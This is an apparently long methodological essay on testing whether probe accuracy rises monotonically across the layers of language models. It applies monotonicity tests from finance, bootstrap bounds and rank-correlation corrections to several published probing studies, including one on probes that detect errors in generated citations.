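Zhou and colleagues ran each of 2,000 reviews through the model three times, masking a different random half of its tokens each time, which gave 6,000 data points per layer. They then tested a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the points at a time.

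If the 6,000 points were independent, an accuracy of 81% would have a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. But the three copies of each review are not independent. In the worst case, they provide no more information than one copy, and the standard error is 0.9 points.

The copies may also have raised the scores. Zhou and colleagues kept the mix of labels equal across the five parts, but they don't mention keeping the copies of a review together. If the copies were assigned at random, about 96% of test points had another copy of the same review in the training data. A probe on LLaDA has 4,096 weights, more than enough to memorise 2,000 reviews, so this leak could have helped the larger models most. An accuracy of 98% is high for reviews with half their tokens hidden. The leak's effect may also differ between layers, which would change the shape of the curves as well as their level.

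### From a distance to a test

To judge a distance of 7.6, one has to know how large a distance noise alone would produce. The null hypothesis is that the true curve is monotone, and the bootstrap can supply the comparison:

1. Draw 2,000 reviews at random with replacement, keeping the three copies of each review together and using the same draw for every layer.
2. Recompute the accuracy at each layer and subtract the original accuracy. What remains is a sample of the noise, with the correlation between layers intact.
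3. Add this noise to a curve that satisfies the null hypothesis, such as a flat line. Fit a monotone curve to the sum and record the distance D.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of recorded distances that are at least as large as the real one.

Step 3 recentres the resampled data. Without this step, every resampled curve would keep SEDD's dip, the recorded distances would be around 7.6 or higher, and the test would almost never reject. Resampling the stored test results accounts only for noise from the test items. Including noise from training the probes would require retraining them in every round.

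Step 3 uses a flat line because, of all monotone curves, it gives the largest distances when noise is added. Statisticians call this the least favourable case. A small downward error in a large upward step still leaves the step going up, but on a flat curve any downward error creates a reversal.

Let e be the noise, f the monotone curve nearest to e, and m any monotone curve. The sum of two monotone curves is monotone, so f + m is monotone, and it is as far from e + m as f is from e. The monotone curve nearest to e + m is at least that close. Adding a true rise to the noise therefore never increases D, so a test that controls false alarms at 5% for a flat curve also controls them for every monotone curve.

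This makes the test reject too rarely when the true curve rises. In *A Projection Framework for Testing Shape Restrictions That Form Convex Cones*, Fang and Seo (2019) set the false-alarm rate at 5% and simulated datasets of 500 to 1,000 observations. Their test rejected monotonicity for 5.2% to 5.9% of datasets from a flat curve, 1.0% to 2.1% from a gently rising one, and at most 0.3% from a steeper one. They had already recentred on a shrunken version of the monotone fit, instead of a flat line, to try to reduce this problem. Recentring on the full monotone fit would make the test reject too often when the true curve is flat, because the fit turns some of the noise into upward steps and the simulated distances come out too small.

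### Applying it to SEDD and MDLM

The bootstrap requires the result for every test item, but Zhou and colleagues report only the accuracies. A formula can replace the bootstrap if every layer has the same standard error SE and the noise is normally distributed with the same correlation r between every pair of layers. The noise then consists of a part shared by all layers, which shifts the whole curve up or down and leaves D unchanged, and a separate part for each layer with variance SE²(1 − r).

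On a flat curve with k layers, the monotone fit absorbs on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of the k units of separate variance, a sum that appears in *On the risk of convex-constrained least squares estimators under misspecification* (2017). For nine layers it absorbs 2.8 units and leaves 6.2. D therefore averages 6.2 × SE²(1 − r), and it exceeds 13.2 × SE²(1 − r) in 5% of cases. At SEDD's accuracies, that 5% threshold is:

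| Independent items | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

SEDD's 7.6 is above five of the six thresholds. The test would fail to reject monotonicity only if the extra copies of each review added no information and the probes at different layers made nearly unrelated errors. Even with only 2,000 independent items, the test rejects if the correlation between the probes' errors is above 0.25. The correlation is probably at least that high, because the probes use the same reviews and the same residual stream, so SEDD's curve is very likely not monotone over the printed layers.

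MDLM's thresholds are about a tenth lower than SEDD's, and its value of 0.25 is below all of them. With 6,000 independent items, r would have to exceed about 0.92 for the test to reject. The small drops after layer 8 are therefore compatible with a true curve that never falls.

They are also compatible with one that falls a little. Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't establish monotonicity, and the less data a study has, the more easily its curves pass. With 100 independent test items and r = 0.8, the threshold would be about 41. A network with the same dip as SEDD would usually pass that test, and its developers could report finding no significant departure from monotonicity. Finance researchers avoid this problem with tests whose null hypothesis is that there is no monotonic increase.

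A bound on the possible drop is more informative than a passed test. If we again assume 2,000 independent items and r = 0.8, the difference between two of MDLM's scores near 84% has a standard error of about 0.52 points. MDLM's largest observed drop is 0.7 points, so the 95% upper bound on the true drop is 0.7 + 1.645 × 0.52, or about 1.6 points. Under these assumptions, MDLM's curve is monotone to within 1.6 points at the printed layers.

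### What the unprinted layers could hide

Zhou and colleagues probed every layer but printed results for only nine of 12 layers in the small models, eight of 28 in Dream and eight of 32 in LLaDA. A drop between two printed layers is enough to refute a monotonic rise, since accuracy must have fallen in at least one step between them, but a partial table can't establish a monotonic rise because accuracy may fall and recover between printed layers.

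Leaving out layers also makes a curve look smoother than it is. In the first section's example with 1,000 test items, noise alone reversed about nine of 31 steps. If a researcher prints only every fourth layer of that curve, each of the seven remaining steps covers four times the true rise. The noise in each difference stays the same if r is unchanged, so the expected number of reversals falls to 0.07. Dream's unbroken rise from layer 0 to layer 17 consists of only four printed steps, so a curve with many small reversals could easily produce it.

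For SEDD, Zhou and colleagues give a range of 77% to 79% in the text for layers 1 to 5, which include the three layers missing from the table. If all three scored 78%, D would rise from 7.6 to about 10.2, because more layers would lie below layer 0. The distance therefore depends on which layers a paper includes, and a comparison between networks should use the same selection for each.

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence about the unprinted layers of the larger models. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, they measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at neighbouring layers, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13 and is lowest from layer 24 on. In Dream, lower values appear as early as layers 2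 to 6 and continue to the end. A deep dip at a single unprinted layer is therefore less likely in the first half of LLaDA than elsewhere.

But it is still possible there. At a cosine of 0.95, the part of the new vector at right angles to the old one is about 0.3 times the new vector's length. A probe measures only one direction, so a change of that size could affect it considerably. Goel and colleagues also used mathematics and programming prompts, not film reviews. The simplest remedy is to print all 84 scores for these four models.

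Some studies measure only a few layers. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports emotion probes at five evenly spaced depths, from the input to the last layer. Five measurements can show that accuracy is higher in the middle than at the start, but they give very little evidence of whether it rises at every layer.

### Whether layer 0 belongs on the curve

Almost all of SEDD's distance comes from layer 0. Excluding it leaves eight scores with a single drop, from 82.1 to 81.8, and reduces D from 7.6 to 0.045. The conclusion about SEDD therefore depends on whether layer 0 counts as a layer.

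Zhou and colleagues treat layer 0 as the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before any layer has processed them. An embedding depends on the token and, in some models, its position, but not on the rest of the text. The information available to a probe also depends on how the researcher summarises a text. Zhou and colleagues average the vectors of all tokens, so the input to a probe at layer 0 roughly reflects which words occur in a review but not how they combine. The words alone are often enough to predict the sentiment.

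*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that uses only weighted word counts, on texts expressing one of ten emotions. The word-count classifier was right 54.6% of the time, a probe on the embeddings 54.5%, and a probe at layer 11 63.6%. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, by contrast, layer 0 is at chance, about 14% for seven classes, which the paper attributes to layer 0 having gathered no information from the sequence. An initial rise is almost certain when a curve starts at chance, but a curve that starts from an average over all the words has to improve on a strong baseline to rise.

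Some papers keep this baseline separate. *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models* (2020) gives the layer-0 accuracy in parentheses, as a baseline without context. Separating it is sensible if the claim is about what layers do once they have begun to process the text, but a claim that the network makes sentiment easier to read than it was in the input has to include layer 0. With layer 0 included, SEDD's layers make sentiment harder to read at first, and its printed accuracy doesn't pass the layer-0 score until layer 8. The final gain over layer 0 is 1.7 points. With 2,000 independent items, this is about three standard errors at r = 0.8 but only 1.4 at r = 0, so even the claim that SEDD ends higher than it starts is less secure than for the other three models.

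It is also unclear whether layer 0 is the embeddings or the output of the first transformer layer. The printed layers end at 11, 27 and 31 in networks of 12, 28 and 32 layers, which usually means that the transformer layers are numbered from zero. Zhou and colleagues also say they took activations from every transformer layer. If layer 0 is the first layer's output, there is no reason to leave it out, and SEDD's dip is a drop between ordinary layers.

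They attribute the dip to SEDD's loss function, which they think leads the early layers to disrupt the separability of the embeddings, which later layers rebuild. The comparison with MDLM makes this plausible, since the two models differ mainly in the loss and MDLM gains 1.3 points between layers 0 and 4. But the comparison uses only one trained network per loss function, and a second SEDD trained from another seed might have a smaller dip or none.

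### Wording that would fit each model

The same bullet point could have reported that accuracy is higher at the last printed layer than at layer 0 in all four models, with an early dip in SEDD and a plateau in the other three. Separate statements could be more precise:

| Model | Wording that fits the printed scores |
|---|---|
| MDLM | Accuracy rises from 80.9% at layer 0 to 84.7% at layer 8, then stays within 0.7 points of that value |
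| SEDD | Accuracy is 81.5% at layer 0 and 77.8% at layer 4, then climbs to 83.2% at layer 11 with one drop of 0.3 points |
| Dream | Accuracy rises from 88.5% at layer 0 to 98.2% at layer 17 and is 98.0% at the three later layers shown |
| LLaDA | Accuracy rises from 86.4% at layer 0 to 98.1% at layer 23 and is within 0.2 points of that at the two later layers shown |

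## Portfolio returns: tests built for claims of steady increase

The test of SEDD and MDLM started from the assumption that the curve is monotone, so a small test set made the test easier to pass. Financial economists have developed tests that start from the opposite assumption, so a researcher who claims a steady increase has to provide evidence for it.

Data on portfolio returns look much like a layer-wise curve. To find out whether a property of stocks predicts their returns, researchers sort the stocks by that property, divide them into ordered groups called portfolios (usually ten), and average each portfolio's monthly returns over several decades. Theory often predicts that the averages rise from each group to the next. According to the Capital Asset Pricing Model (CAPM), stocks that react more strongly to movements of the whole market (those with a higher beta) should earn more on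 average. According to the liquidity preference hypothesis, government debt should earn more the longer it takes to mature.

### Why the top and bottom groups are not enough

Researchers used to check such predictions by comparing the highest and lowest groups with a t-test. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, object that this ignores the groups in between. One of their examples uses US Treasury bills, which are loans to the government for up to a year. The table gives the bills' average extra return over a one-month bill, in percent per month.

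| Months to maturity | 1964–2001 | 1964–1972 | 1973–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.068 |
| 6 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| 7 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| 9 | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.018 | 0.087 |
| 11 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.085 |

Over the full period, eleven-month bills earned 0.050 points more than two-month bills, a clear difference (t = 2.42). But the premium fell twice as maturity increased, and the drop from nine to ten months was nearly a third as large as the overall rise. Patton and Timmermann's test gives no evidence of a steady increase (p = 0.95).

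The contrast is much sharper for stocks sorted by their returns over the past year. From 1963 to 2006, those with the highest past returns went on to earn 1.47 percentage points a month more than those with the lowest (t = 5.7). In the same data, the test for a steady increase gives p = 0.29, because average returns fall by 0.10 points between the fourth and fifth groups. *Characteristic-Sorted Portfolios* (2018) also treats the top-minus-bottom difference as a proxy for monotonicity and names a direct test as the chief goal for further work.

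### The monotonic relation test

Patton and Timmermann call their test the monotonic relation (MR) test. For groups numbered from 0 to N, it works as follows:

1. Compute the N differences between neighbouring groups, each higher group minus the one below it, and divide each by its standard error.
2. Take the smallest of these t-statistics. A curve rises at every step exactly when its smallest step is positive, so a high value supports the claim.
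3. Take as the null hypothesis that every true difference is zero or negative. The least favourable case is a flat line, because it produces high values of the statistic more often than a falling one does.
4. Simulate the flat line with the bootstrap. Redraw months with replacement, using the same months for every group so that the correlations between groups survive, and subtract the original differences from the redrawn ones. Record the smallest t-statistic each time.
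5. The p-value is the share of recorded values that are higher than the real one.

Returns in neighbouring months may be related, so Patton and Timmermann redraw blocks of consecutive months, averaging ten months each, instead of single months. They also try a version of the test that compares all pairs of groups, not just neighbouring groups. For each of the eight stock characteristics they study, the two versions lead to the same conclusion in the 1963–2006 data.

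A test that depends on the smallest step can miss a clear but uneven rise. Patton and Timmermann therefore add two tests with a flat line as the null hypothesis. The Up statistic is the sum of all the rises between neighbours, and the Down statistic is the sum of all the falls. For the Treasury bills these are 0.070 and 0.020, and their difference is the top-minus-bottom gap of 0.050. The Up test gives p < 0.001 and the Down test p = 0.37, so the premium rises somewhere, and the falls are no larger than noise around a flat line could produce.

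Patton and Timmermann also report a test by Wolak (1989), which compares the data with the best-fitting monotone pattern and, like the isotonic test of SEDD, takes monotonicity as its null hypothesis. Its p-value for the Treasury bills is 0.036, which is evidence against a steady increase. This result comes from the first nine years, when the premium fell from 0.069 for nine-month bills to 0.018 for ten-month bills. An earlier study attributed the drop to unusual trading costs for nine-month bills. From 1973 on, neither test rejects its null hypothesis (p = 0.34 for Wolak and 0.63 for MR), so the later data neither refute a steady increase nor establish one.

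### Where the null hypothesis is too narrow

In step 3, the only alternative to a strict increase is a curve that never rises. Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, point out that this leaves out curves that rise in some places and fall in others, as well as curves that rise and then level off. Neither kind is strictly increasing, so a test of strict increase should keep its false-alarm rate at 5% for them too, but the MR test doesn't.

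The reason is that on a flat line with many steps, the smallest step is nearly always a fall. To be unusual for a flat line, a curve only has to avoid large falls. Now suppose that the true curve is flat at one step and climbs steeply at all the others. The steep steps are never the smallest, so the result depends on the flat one, and a single flat step seldom produces a large fall by chance. If the measured steps are independent, the test then declares a strict increase with probability α^(1/N), where α is the nominal false-alarm rate. For α = 0.05 this gives:

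| Number of steps | t-statistic that the smallest step must exceed | Highest rate of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 47% |
| 9 | −0.57 | 72% |
| 31 | −1.33 | 91% |

With nine steps or more, a curve can pass the MR test even if it visibly falls at some steps. When Patton and Timmermann sorted stocks by beta, the average return fell at five of nine steps and the top group's lead over the bottom one had a t-statistic of only 0.34, yet the curve passed the test as strictly increasing (p = 0.04). It passed because the falls were small compared with what a flat line would produce. Small falls support an increase only for someone who already believes that the relation goes steadily up or steadily down. The CAPM implies this, because it makes expected return a linear function of beta, but a researcher testing the CAPM can hardly assume it.

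Romano and Wolf confirmed the problem in simulations with ten independent steps and 120 months of data. With nine equal rises and one flat step, the MR test falsely indicated a steady increase in up to about 70% of datasets. With five rises and five falls a tenth as large, the rate was up to 15%. The rates were lower, though still too high, when neighbouring steps were strongly positively correlated. In earlier simulations by Patton and Timmermann, the test almost never indicated a steady increase for a non-monotone pattern once the steps were large. But their patterns all contained substantial falls, and none combined steep rises with one nearly flat step.

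### Requiring every step to rise

The null hypothesis has to be that at least one step is flat or falling if the test is to control false claims for every curve that is not strictly increasing. Romano and Wolf keep the smallest t-statistic and offer three ways to set its threshold. All three assume that one step is exactly flat, but they make different assumptions about how steep the others are.

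The constrained-estimate test is the most powerful of the three because it uses the measured sizes of the other steps, but it produced slightly too many false positives in some simulations. The two-step test replaces the measured sizes with upper confidence limits. The conservative test treats the other steps as infinitely steep, so only the flat step can be the smallest, and the threshold is that of a single one-sided test, about 1.645. The two-step and conservative tests performed almost identically, so Romano and Wolf recommend the conservative one, which is much easier to carry out. They reserve the MR test for cases where the relation must be monotone and only its direction is in doubt.

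The conservative test supports a claim of strict increase only if every step is significant at the 5% level on its own. It needs no correction for multiple testing, even with 31 steps, because a false claim requires every flat or falling step to pass its test. That happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the other steps do. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Frahm (2018), in *An Intersection-Union Test for the Sharpe Ratio*, uses the same logic to show that one investment strategy is at least as good as every alternative.

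The conservative test has less power. In a simulation with ten equal rises of 0.2 standard deviations each, it detected the increase in fewer than 5% of datasets. When Romano and Wolf covered the same total rise in five steps of 0.4, the test nearly always detected it. They warn that choosing the number of groups after looking at the data would invalidate all of these tests.

The choice of test can change the conclusion drawn from real data. Romano and Wolf sorted companies of similar size into five groups by one month's return and tested whether the next month's return fell steadily from group to group, using 1,008 months of data. For mid-sized companies, returns fell at all four steps between groups, and the weakest step had a t-statistic of 1.33. This exceeded the MR test's threshold of 0.13 but not the conservative test's threshold of 1.67, so only the MR test found a strict decrease.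 For small companies, the weakest step had a t-statistic of 2.02, and both tests found a strict decrease.

### From months to test items

The same methods apply to probes, with layers in place of portfolios and test items in place of months. Each item has a 1 or 0 for each of 32 layers, depending on whether that layer's probe got it right, just as each month has a return for each of ten portfolios. The bootstrap redraws items jointly across layers, as in the test of SEDD. The order of the items normally doesn't matter, so the bootstrap doesn't need to draw blocks of neighbouring items.

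The weakness of the MR test is more serious for layers than for portfolios because there are more steps and probe curves commonly rise and then level off. If 21 of 31 steps are steep and 10 are flat, the formula gives a probability of 0.05^(10/31), or 38%, for a false claim of strict increase. Neighbouring steps also share a layer. If layer 15 scores too low, the step into it looks too small and the step out of it too large. If all layers are equally noisy and every pair has the same correlation, neighbouring steps have a correlation of −0.5. In Romano and Wolf's simulations with two steps, negative correlation made false claims more frequent. Another obstacle is practical, as the ready-made version in R Documentation's *Testing the monotonic relationship in asset returns* accepts at most 15 groups.

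The conservative test avoids the false claims but needs a great many items. Consider again the probe whose true accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.85 in 31 equal steps of 0.0048, with a correlation of 0.8 between layers. For an 80% chance that all 31 steps pass, each must pass with probability 0.8^(1/31) = 0.993, if the steps are treated as independent. The true step must then exceed the threshold of 1.645 standard errors by another 2.45, which makes it about 4.1 standard errors in all. The standard error of a step is 0.264/√n for n test items, so

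n = (4.1 × 0.264/0.0048)² ≈ 50,000.

Dependence between the steps could reduce the power to 78% at worst. With fewer items, the chance of success falls quickly:

| Test items | Power for one step | Power for all 31 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 57% | below one in ten million |
| 20,000 | 83% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 94% | 13% |
| 40,000 | 98% | 51% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 80% |

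This example is favourable because all the steps are equal. If one step were half as large as the rest, that step alone would require about 74,000 items for 80% power. If the curve had a true plateau, no number of items would be enough.

Testing fewer layers greatly reduces the number of items needed. If the researcher decides in advance to test only every fourth layer, seven steps of 0.019 remain, and about 2,300 items are enough, assuming the correlation between layers four apart is still 0.8. If that correlation is 0.5, about 5,700 items are needed. The result covers only the layers tested.

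Another option is to test which steps rise instead of whether all of them do. Zhao and Kaplan (2025), in *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity*, remark that data are rarely strong enough to establish an increase everywhere. Their method tests each step separately and returns an "inner" set of steps which, with 95% confidence, contains only true rises. This method needs a correction for multiple testing, because any one of the 31 tests could add a false step to the set. In the example, a step has to rise by about 2.9 standard errors to be included. The inner set would contain about four of the 31 steps with 10,000 items, and about 27 with 50,000. A paper could then report the steps where its curve demonstrably rises and make no claim about the others.

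### Bounding the largest drop

Few conclusions about a network depend on whether accuracy rises by half a point at every single layer. What usually matters is that it never falls by much, and researchers can show this with far fewer items. Let m_i be the true score at layer i. The largest true drop between any earlier and any later layer is

M = max (m_i − m_j) over all pairs with i < j,

and the curve is monotone within a tolerance δ if M is no larger than δ. *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) also measures departures from monotonicity by the largest move in the wrong direction. The maximum has to cover all pairs, which for 32 layers means 496, because ten successive drops of 0.01 add up to a drop of 0.10.

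The largest measured drop is not a safe estimate of M, since noise could have hidden part of a true one. An upper limit for every pair at once solves this. Romano and Wolf use such limits for neighbouring steps in their two-step test, and the same method works for all pairs:

1. For each pair of layers, compute the measured drop d_ij, the earlier score minus the later one, and its paired standard error s_ij.
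2. Redraw the test items with replacement and compute the drops d*_ij and standard errors s*_ij again. Record the largest value of (d_ij − d*_ij)/s*_ij over all pairs, which shows how far a sample can understate a drop.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and let c be the value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.
4. The upper limit for each pair is d_ij + c × s_ij.

With about 95% confidence, all the true drops lie below their limits, so the largest limit is an upper bound on M. Every redraw has to supply all the pairs together, because pairs that share a layer also share its noise. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) computes all of its comparisons from the same simulated data for this reason. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrapping ranks instead, because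 the intervals are too short when the true values nearly tie, as those of neighbouring layers often do.

The division in step 2 can also fail. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes that a redraw can produce a zero denominator in a ratio of this kind. With probes, this happens when two layers agree on every redrawn item. Using the original s_ij in the denominator avoids the problem unless the two probes never disagree.

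For 32 layers with equal correlations, c is about 3.6. On the example curve with 1,000 items, the largest measured drop is typically about 0.013 and s is 0.0083, so the upper bound on M is about 0.043.

A researcher who wants only the bound on M can get a tighter one by using 1.645 in place of c. Suppose the largest true drop is from layer 12 to layer 17. The ordinary one-sided limit for that pair is above the true drop 95% of the time, and the largest of the 496 limits is at least as high. The bound on M is therefore valid without a correction for the number of pairs, and in the example it falls from 0.043 to 0.027. The bound of 1.6 points for MDLM in the previous section also used 1.645. With simultaneous limits for its nine printed layers, it would be about 2.2 points. Simultaneous limits are worth using when a researcher also wants to make statements about particular pairs after seeing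 the curve, for example that accuracy drops by no more than 0.02 anywhere after layer 10.

Like the test of SEDD, both bounds leave out noise from training the probes.

### Choosing the tolerance before looking

A paper can always report the bound on M, because the bound is valid even without a tolerance. The tolerance determines whether the bound is small enough to justify calling the curve monotone. A researcher who chooses the tolerance after seeing the bound can make any curve pass, for example by setting it to 0.05 when the bound is 0.043.

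A sensible tolerance depends on what the claim is for. If the claim is that a network builds up a concept gradually, a reader might accept drops of up to a tenth of the expected rise, or 0.015 in the example. If developers want to know whether they can attach a monitor to any late layer, the tolerance should be the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. This choice can't come from a formula. *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* uses a threshold that shrinks as the sample grows, but the threshold includes a constant that the theory doesn't determine and that, according to the paper, has a great influence in practice.

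The next question is whether the planned test set is large enough. A pilot study, or data from another model, can supply the standard error and the correlation between layers. For the example curve, an 80% chance of a bound below the tolerance takes about this many items:

| Tolerance | Using 1.645 for each pair | Using simultaneous limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.01 | 5,300 | 12,000 |
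| 0.005 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| 0 (strictly monotone) | 50,000 | 110,000 |

A tolerance of 0.015 takes about 3,000 items with the simpler limits, a sixteenth of what strict monotonicity requires.

These numbers apply to a steadily rising curve, where the expected increase at each step adds to the margin allowed by the tolerance. On a flat curve, a tolerance of 0.02 requires about 4,000 items instead of 1,900, so a researcher who expects a long plateau should plan for closer to 4,000. A flat or very slightly declining curve can also pass the tolerance test, so a claim of growth needs a second test, a paired comparison showing that the last layer scores higher than the first. Because the claim requires both results, each test can use the 5% level without a correction for multiple testing.

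## Citation-error probes: rank correlation between layer and score

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested the shape of their curves, which neither Alain and Bengio nor Zhou and colleagues did. They trained probes to detect errors in the references that a language model writes, and for each curve they calculated the correlation between layer number and probe score, with a p-value. This takes far less data than testing every step between layers, but it supports a weaker claim, and the p-values depend on an assumption that the layers of a network don't meet.

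Chen and colleagues asked nine models for references on 50 topics in computer science. Each model received 24 prompts per topic, one for each combination of eight citation styles and three list lengths (5, 10 or 15 references). Each produced about 12,000 references. A program compared the authors, title, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) with OpenAlex, an open index of research. A language model with web search then reviewed the references that did not fully match. Two experts agreed with 93% of a random sample of 200 labels.

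The probes use the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. For each field and layer, a logistic regression uses the activations of one token in the field to predict whether the field is wrong. All references on a topic went into the same set, with ten topics (20%) used for testing. Splitting by topic was a good decision because a model that gets 24 prompts about the same topic probably cites some papers repeatedly. A random split would have put copies of the same reference in both sets, as may have happened with the film reviews.

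| Field | Course of the AUROC | ρ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | Fluctuates narrowly around 0.878 | 0.763 | 0.0000004 |
| Authors | 0.892 at layer 8, 0.935 at layer 46, then lower | 0.600 | 0.0003 |
| Title | Dips early, highest at layer 64 (0.888) | 0.554 | 0.0010 |
| Venue | Stays around 0.824 | 0.371 | 0.037 |
| Year | 0.830 at layer 2, 0.790 by layer 62 | −0.516 | 0.0025 |

Chen and colleagues describe the trends for authors, title and DOI as significant and positive, and the trend for year as negative. They also say, more strongly, that the year signal "degrades monotonically after the initial layers" and that the title signal "strengthens monotonically through the final layers".

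### What a rank correlation measures

The coefficient ρ in the table is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score by its rank, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest, and compares this with the rank of the layer. If d is the difference between the two ranks at a layer, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 if every later layer scores higher than every earlier one, −1 if every later layer scores lower, and near 0 if the order of the scores has little to do with depth. For the p-value, the usual method compares

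t = ρ √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

with a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

Chen and colleagues don't state n, but the formula reproduces all five of their p-values with n = 32. For the title field, it gives t = 3.65 and p = 0.0010, whereas n = 64 would give p = 0.000002. Every layer number they mention when describing the curves is also even. They therefore seem to have used only the 32 even-numbered layers and counted each as an independent observation, although they write that they plot all 64.

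The closely related Mann-Kendall test is easier to interpret because it counts pairs. Its statistic S is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower. If the values are independent and have no trend, S averages zero and, without ties, has a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. *Warming trend in cold season of the Yangtze River Delta* (2018) applies this formula to temperature records. For 32 layers, there are 496 pairs and the standard deviation of S is about 62.

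A curve then needs S = 122 for a significant upward trend at the 5% level, with 309 pairs going up and 187 going down. The trend can therefore be significant even if the later layer has the lower score in more than a third of all pairs. SEDD's measured curve goes down in 5 of its 36 pairs, which gives a Mann-Kendall p-value of 0.009 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.82. The trend is significantly upward by both tests, but the early dip makes it very unlikely that the true curve is monotone.

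Chen and colleagues state their null hypothesis in the usual way, as "no monotonic association" between AUROC and depth. If the test's assumptions hold, rejecting this hypothesis supports the claim that later layers tend to score higher (or lower) than earlier ones. It does not establish that the curve is monotonic, although the wording may suggest that it does.

None of the five measured curves is monotone, since a monotone curve without ties has a coefficient of exactly 1 or −1. The claim about the year field covers only the layers after the first few, so the coefficient of −0.516 makes it doubtful but does not directly refute it. All five curves start relatively high at layers 2 to 4 and drop through layers 6 to 10. If, for the year, layers 2 and 4 have the two highest scores, layers 6, 8 and 10 have the three lowest, and the score then falls at every step from layer 12 to layer 64, ρ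 is −0.553. Any other ranks for layers 6 to 10 make ρ more negative. So if layers 2 and 4 do rank that high, the score must rise somewhere after layer 10 to give the reported −0.516. A safer claim would be that the AUROC falls from 0.830 at layer 2 to 0.790 at layer 62.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change. The DOI curve has by far the strongest correlation with depth, even though Chen and colleagues describe it as comparatively stable. The curve for the authors field has a weaker correlation, although it rises by more than four points. Their table of trends lists venue as "increasing", but its highest measured score is at layer 4. Measuring how much later layers improve detection requires the difference in AUROC between late and early layers, with an interval around it.

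### Neighbouring layers resemble each other

The p-values assume that, without a trend, every ordering of the 32 scores is equally likely. This would still be true if the noise were equally correlated between all pairs of layers, as in the earlier examples. But layers 20 and 22 have more in common than layers 20 and 60. If chance makes the score at layer 20 too high, the score at layer 22 is probably too high as well, and the error fades only gradually. This serial correlation makes the measured curve drift up or down for long stretches, which looks like a trend.

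Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, simulated series of 50 points that had no trend but a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring points. The Mann-Kendall test, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, detected an upward trend in 20% of them. The rate was still 21% with 1,000 points, so longer series don't solve the problem.

They also derive how much serial correlation increases the variance of the statistic in long series. Let f be the correlation between the ranks of neighbouring layers when the true curve is flat, and suppose that it falls to f² for layers two measurements apart, f³ for three, and so on. The variance is then

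1 + 2(f + f² + f³ + …) = (1 + f)/(1 − f)

times as large as for independent layers. The test behaves roughly as if it had only

n(1 − f)/(1 + f)

independent observations. With f = 0.8, the variance is nine times as large, and 32 layers count as about 3.6. Even if four truly independent scores were in perfect order, the two-sided p-value would be 0.083.

Researchers have long used this effective number to study rivers and climate. *Re-evaluation of the Power of the Mann-Kendall Test for Detecting Monotonic Trends* traces the idea to Bayley and Hammersley (1946) and dates its first use with Spearman's test to 1976. Yue and Wang (2004), in *The Mann-Kendall Test Modified by Effective Sample Size to Detect Trend*, used it to correct the Mann-Kendall test for hydrological records.

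The same factor applies to Spearman's coefficient. With a normal approximation, it changes the results for the citation probes as follows:

| f | Effective number of layers | Trends still significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | All five |
| 0.2 | 21 | All except venue |
| 0.6 | 8 | DOI |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | None |

The formula somewhat overstates the increase in variance for a series this short. At f = 0.8 and 32 layers, the variance increases by a factor closer to seven than to the formula's nine, but no trend would be significant even with a factor of seven.

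The published numbers are not enough to calculate the actual f, and it would be hard to estimate even with all 32 scores. A real trend also makes neighbouring scores similar, so a correction that attributes this similarity to noise removes part of the trend. Romano and Tirlea divide the statistic by an estimate of its standard deviation that accounts for the correlation between neighbours. This lowered the false-alarm rate for their 50-point series to about 5%.

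*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests whether a score computed at each layer predicts how well adding a vector to the activations there steers the model. The correlation is 0.777, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the layers produced one as high. The paper acknowledges that shuffling destroys the serial correlation between layers, and it addresses this with a partial correlation that removes the linear effect of depth. But neighbouring layers can still resemble each other after that, and the p-value for the partial correlation treats all 130 combinations of layer and task family as independent.

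### Layers, topics or models as the sample

Correcting for serial correlation doesn't settle the more basic question of what the researcher has sampled. A p-value or confidence interval describes how a result would vary if someone drew the sample again, but nobody can draw another 32 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model has 64 layers, and the probes already cover half of them at regular intervals. With unlimited test data, each trained probe would have an exact AUROC, and the rank correlation between these values and depth would be a fixed number.

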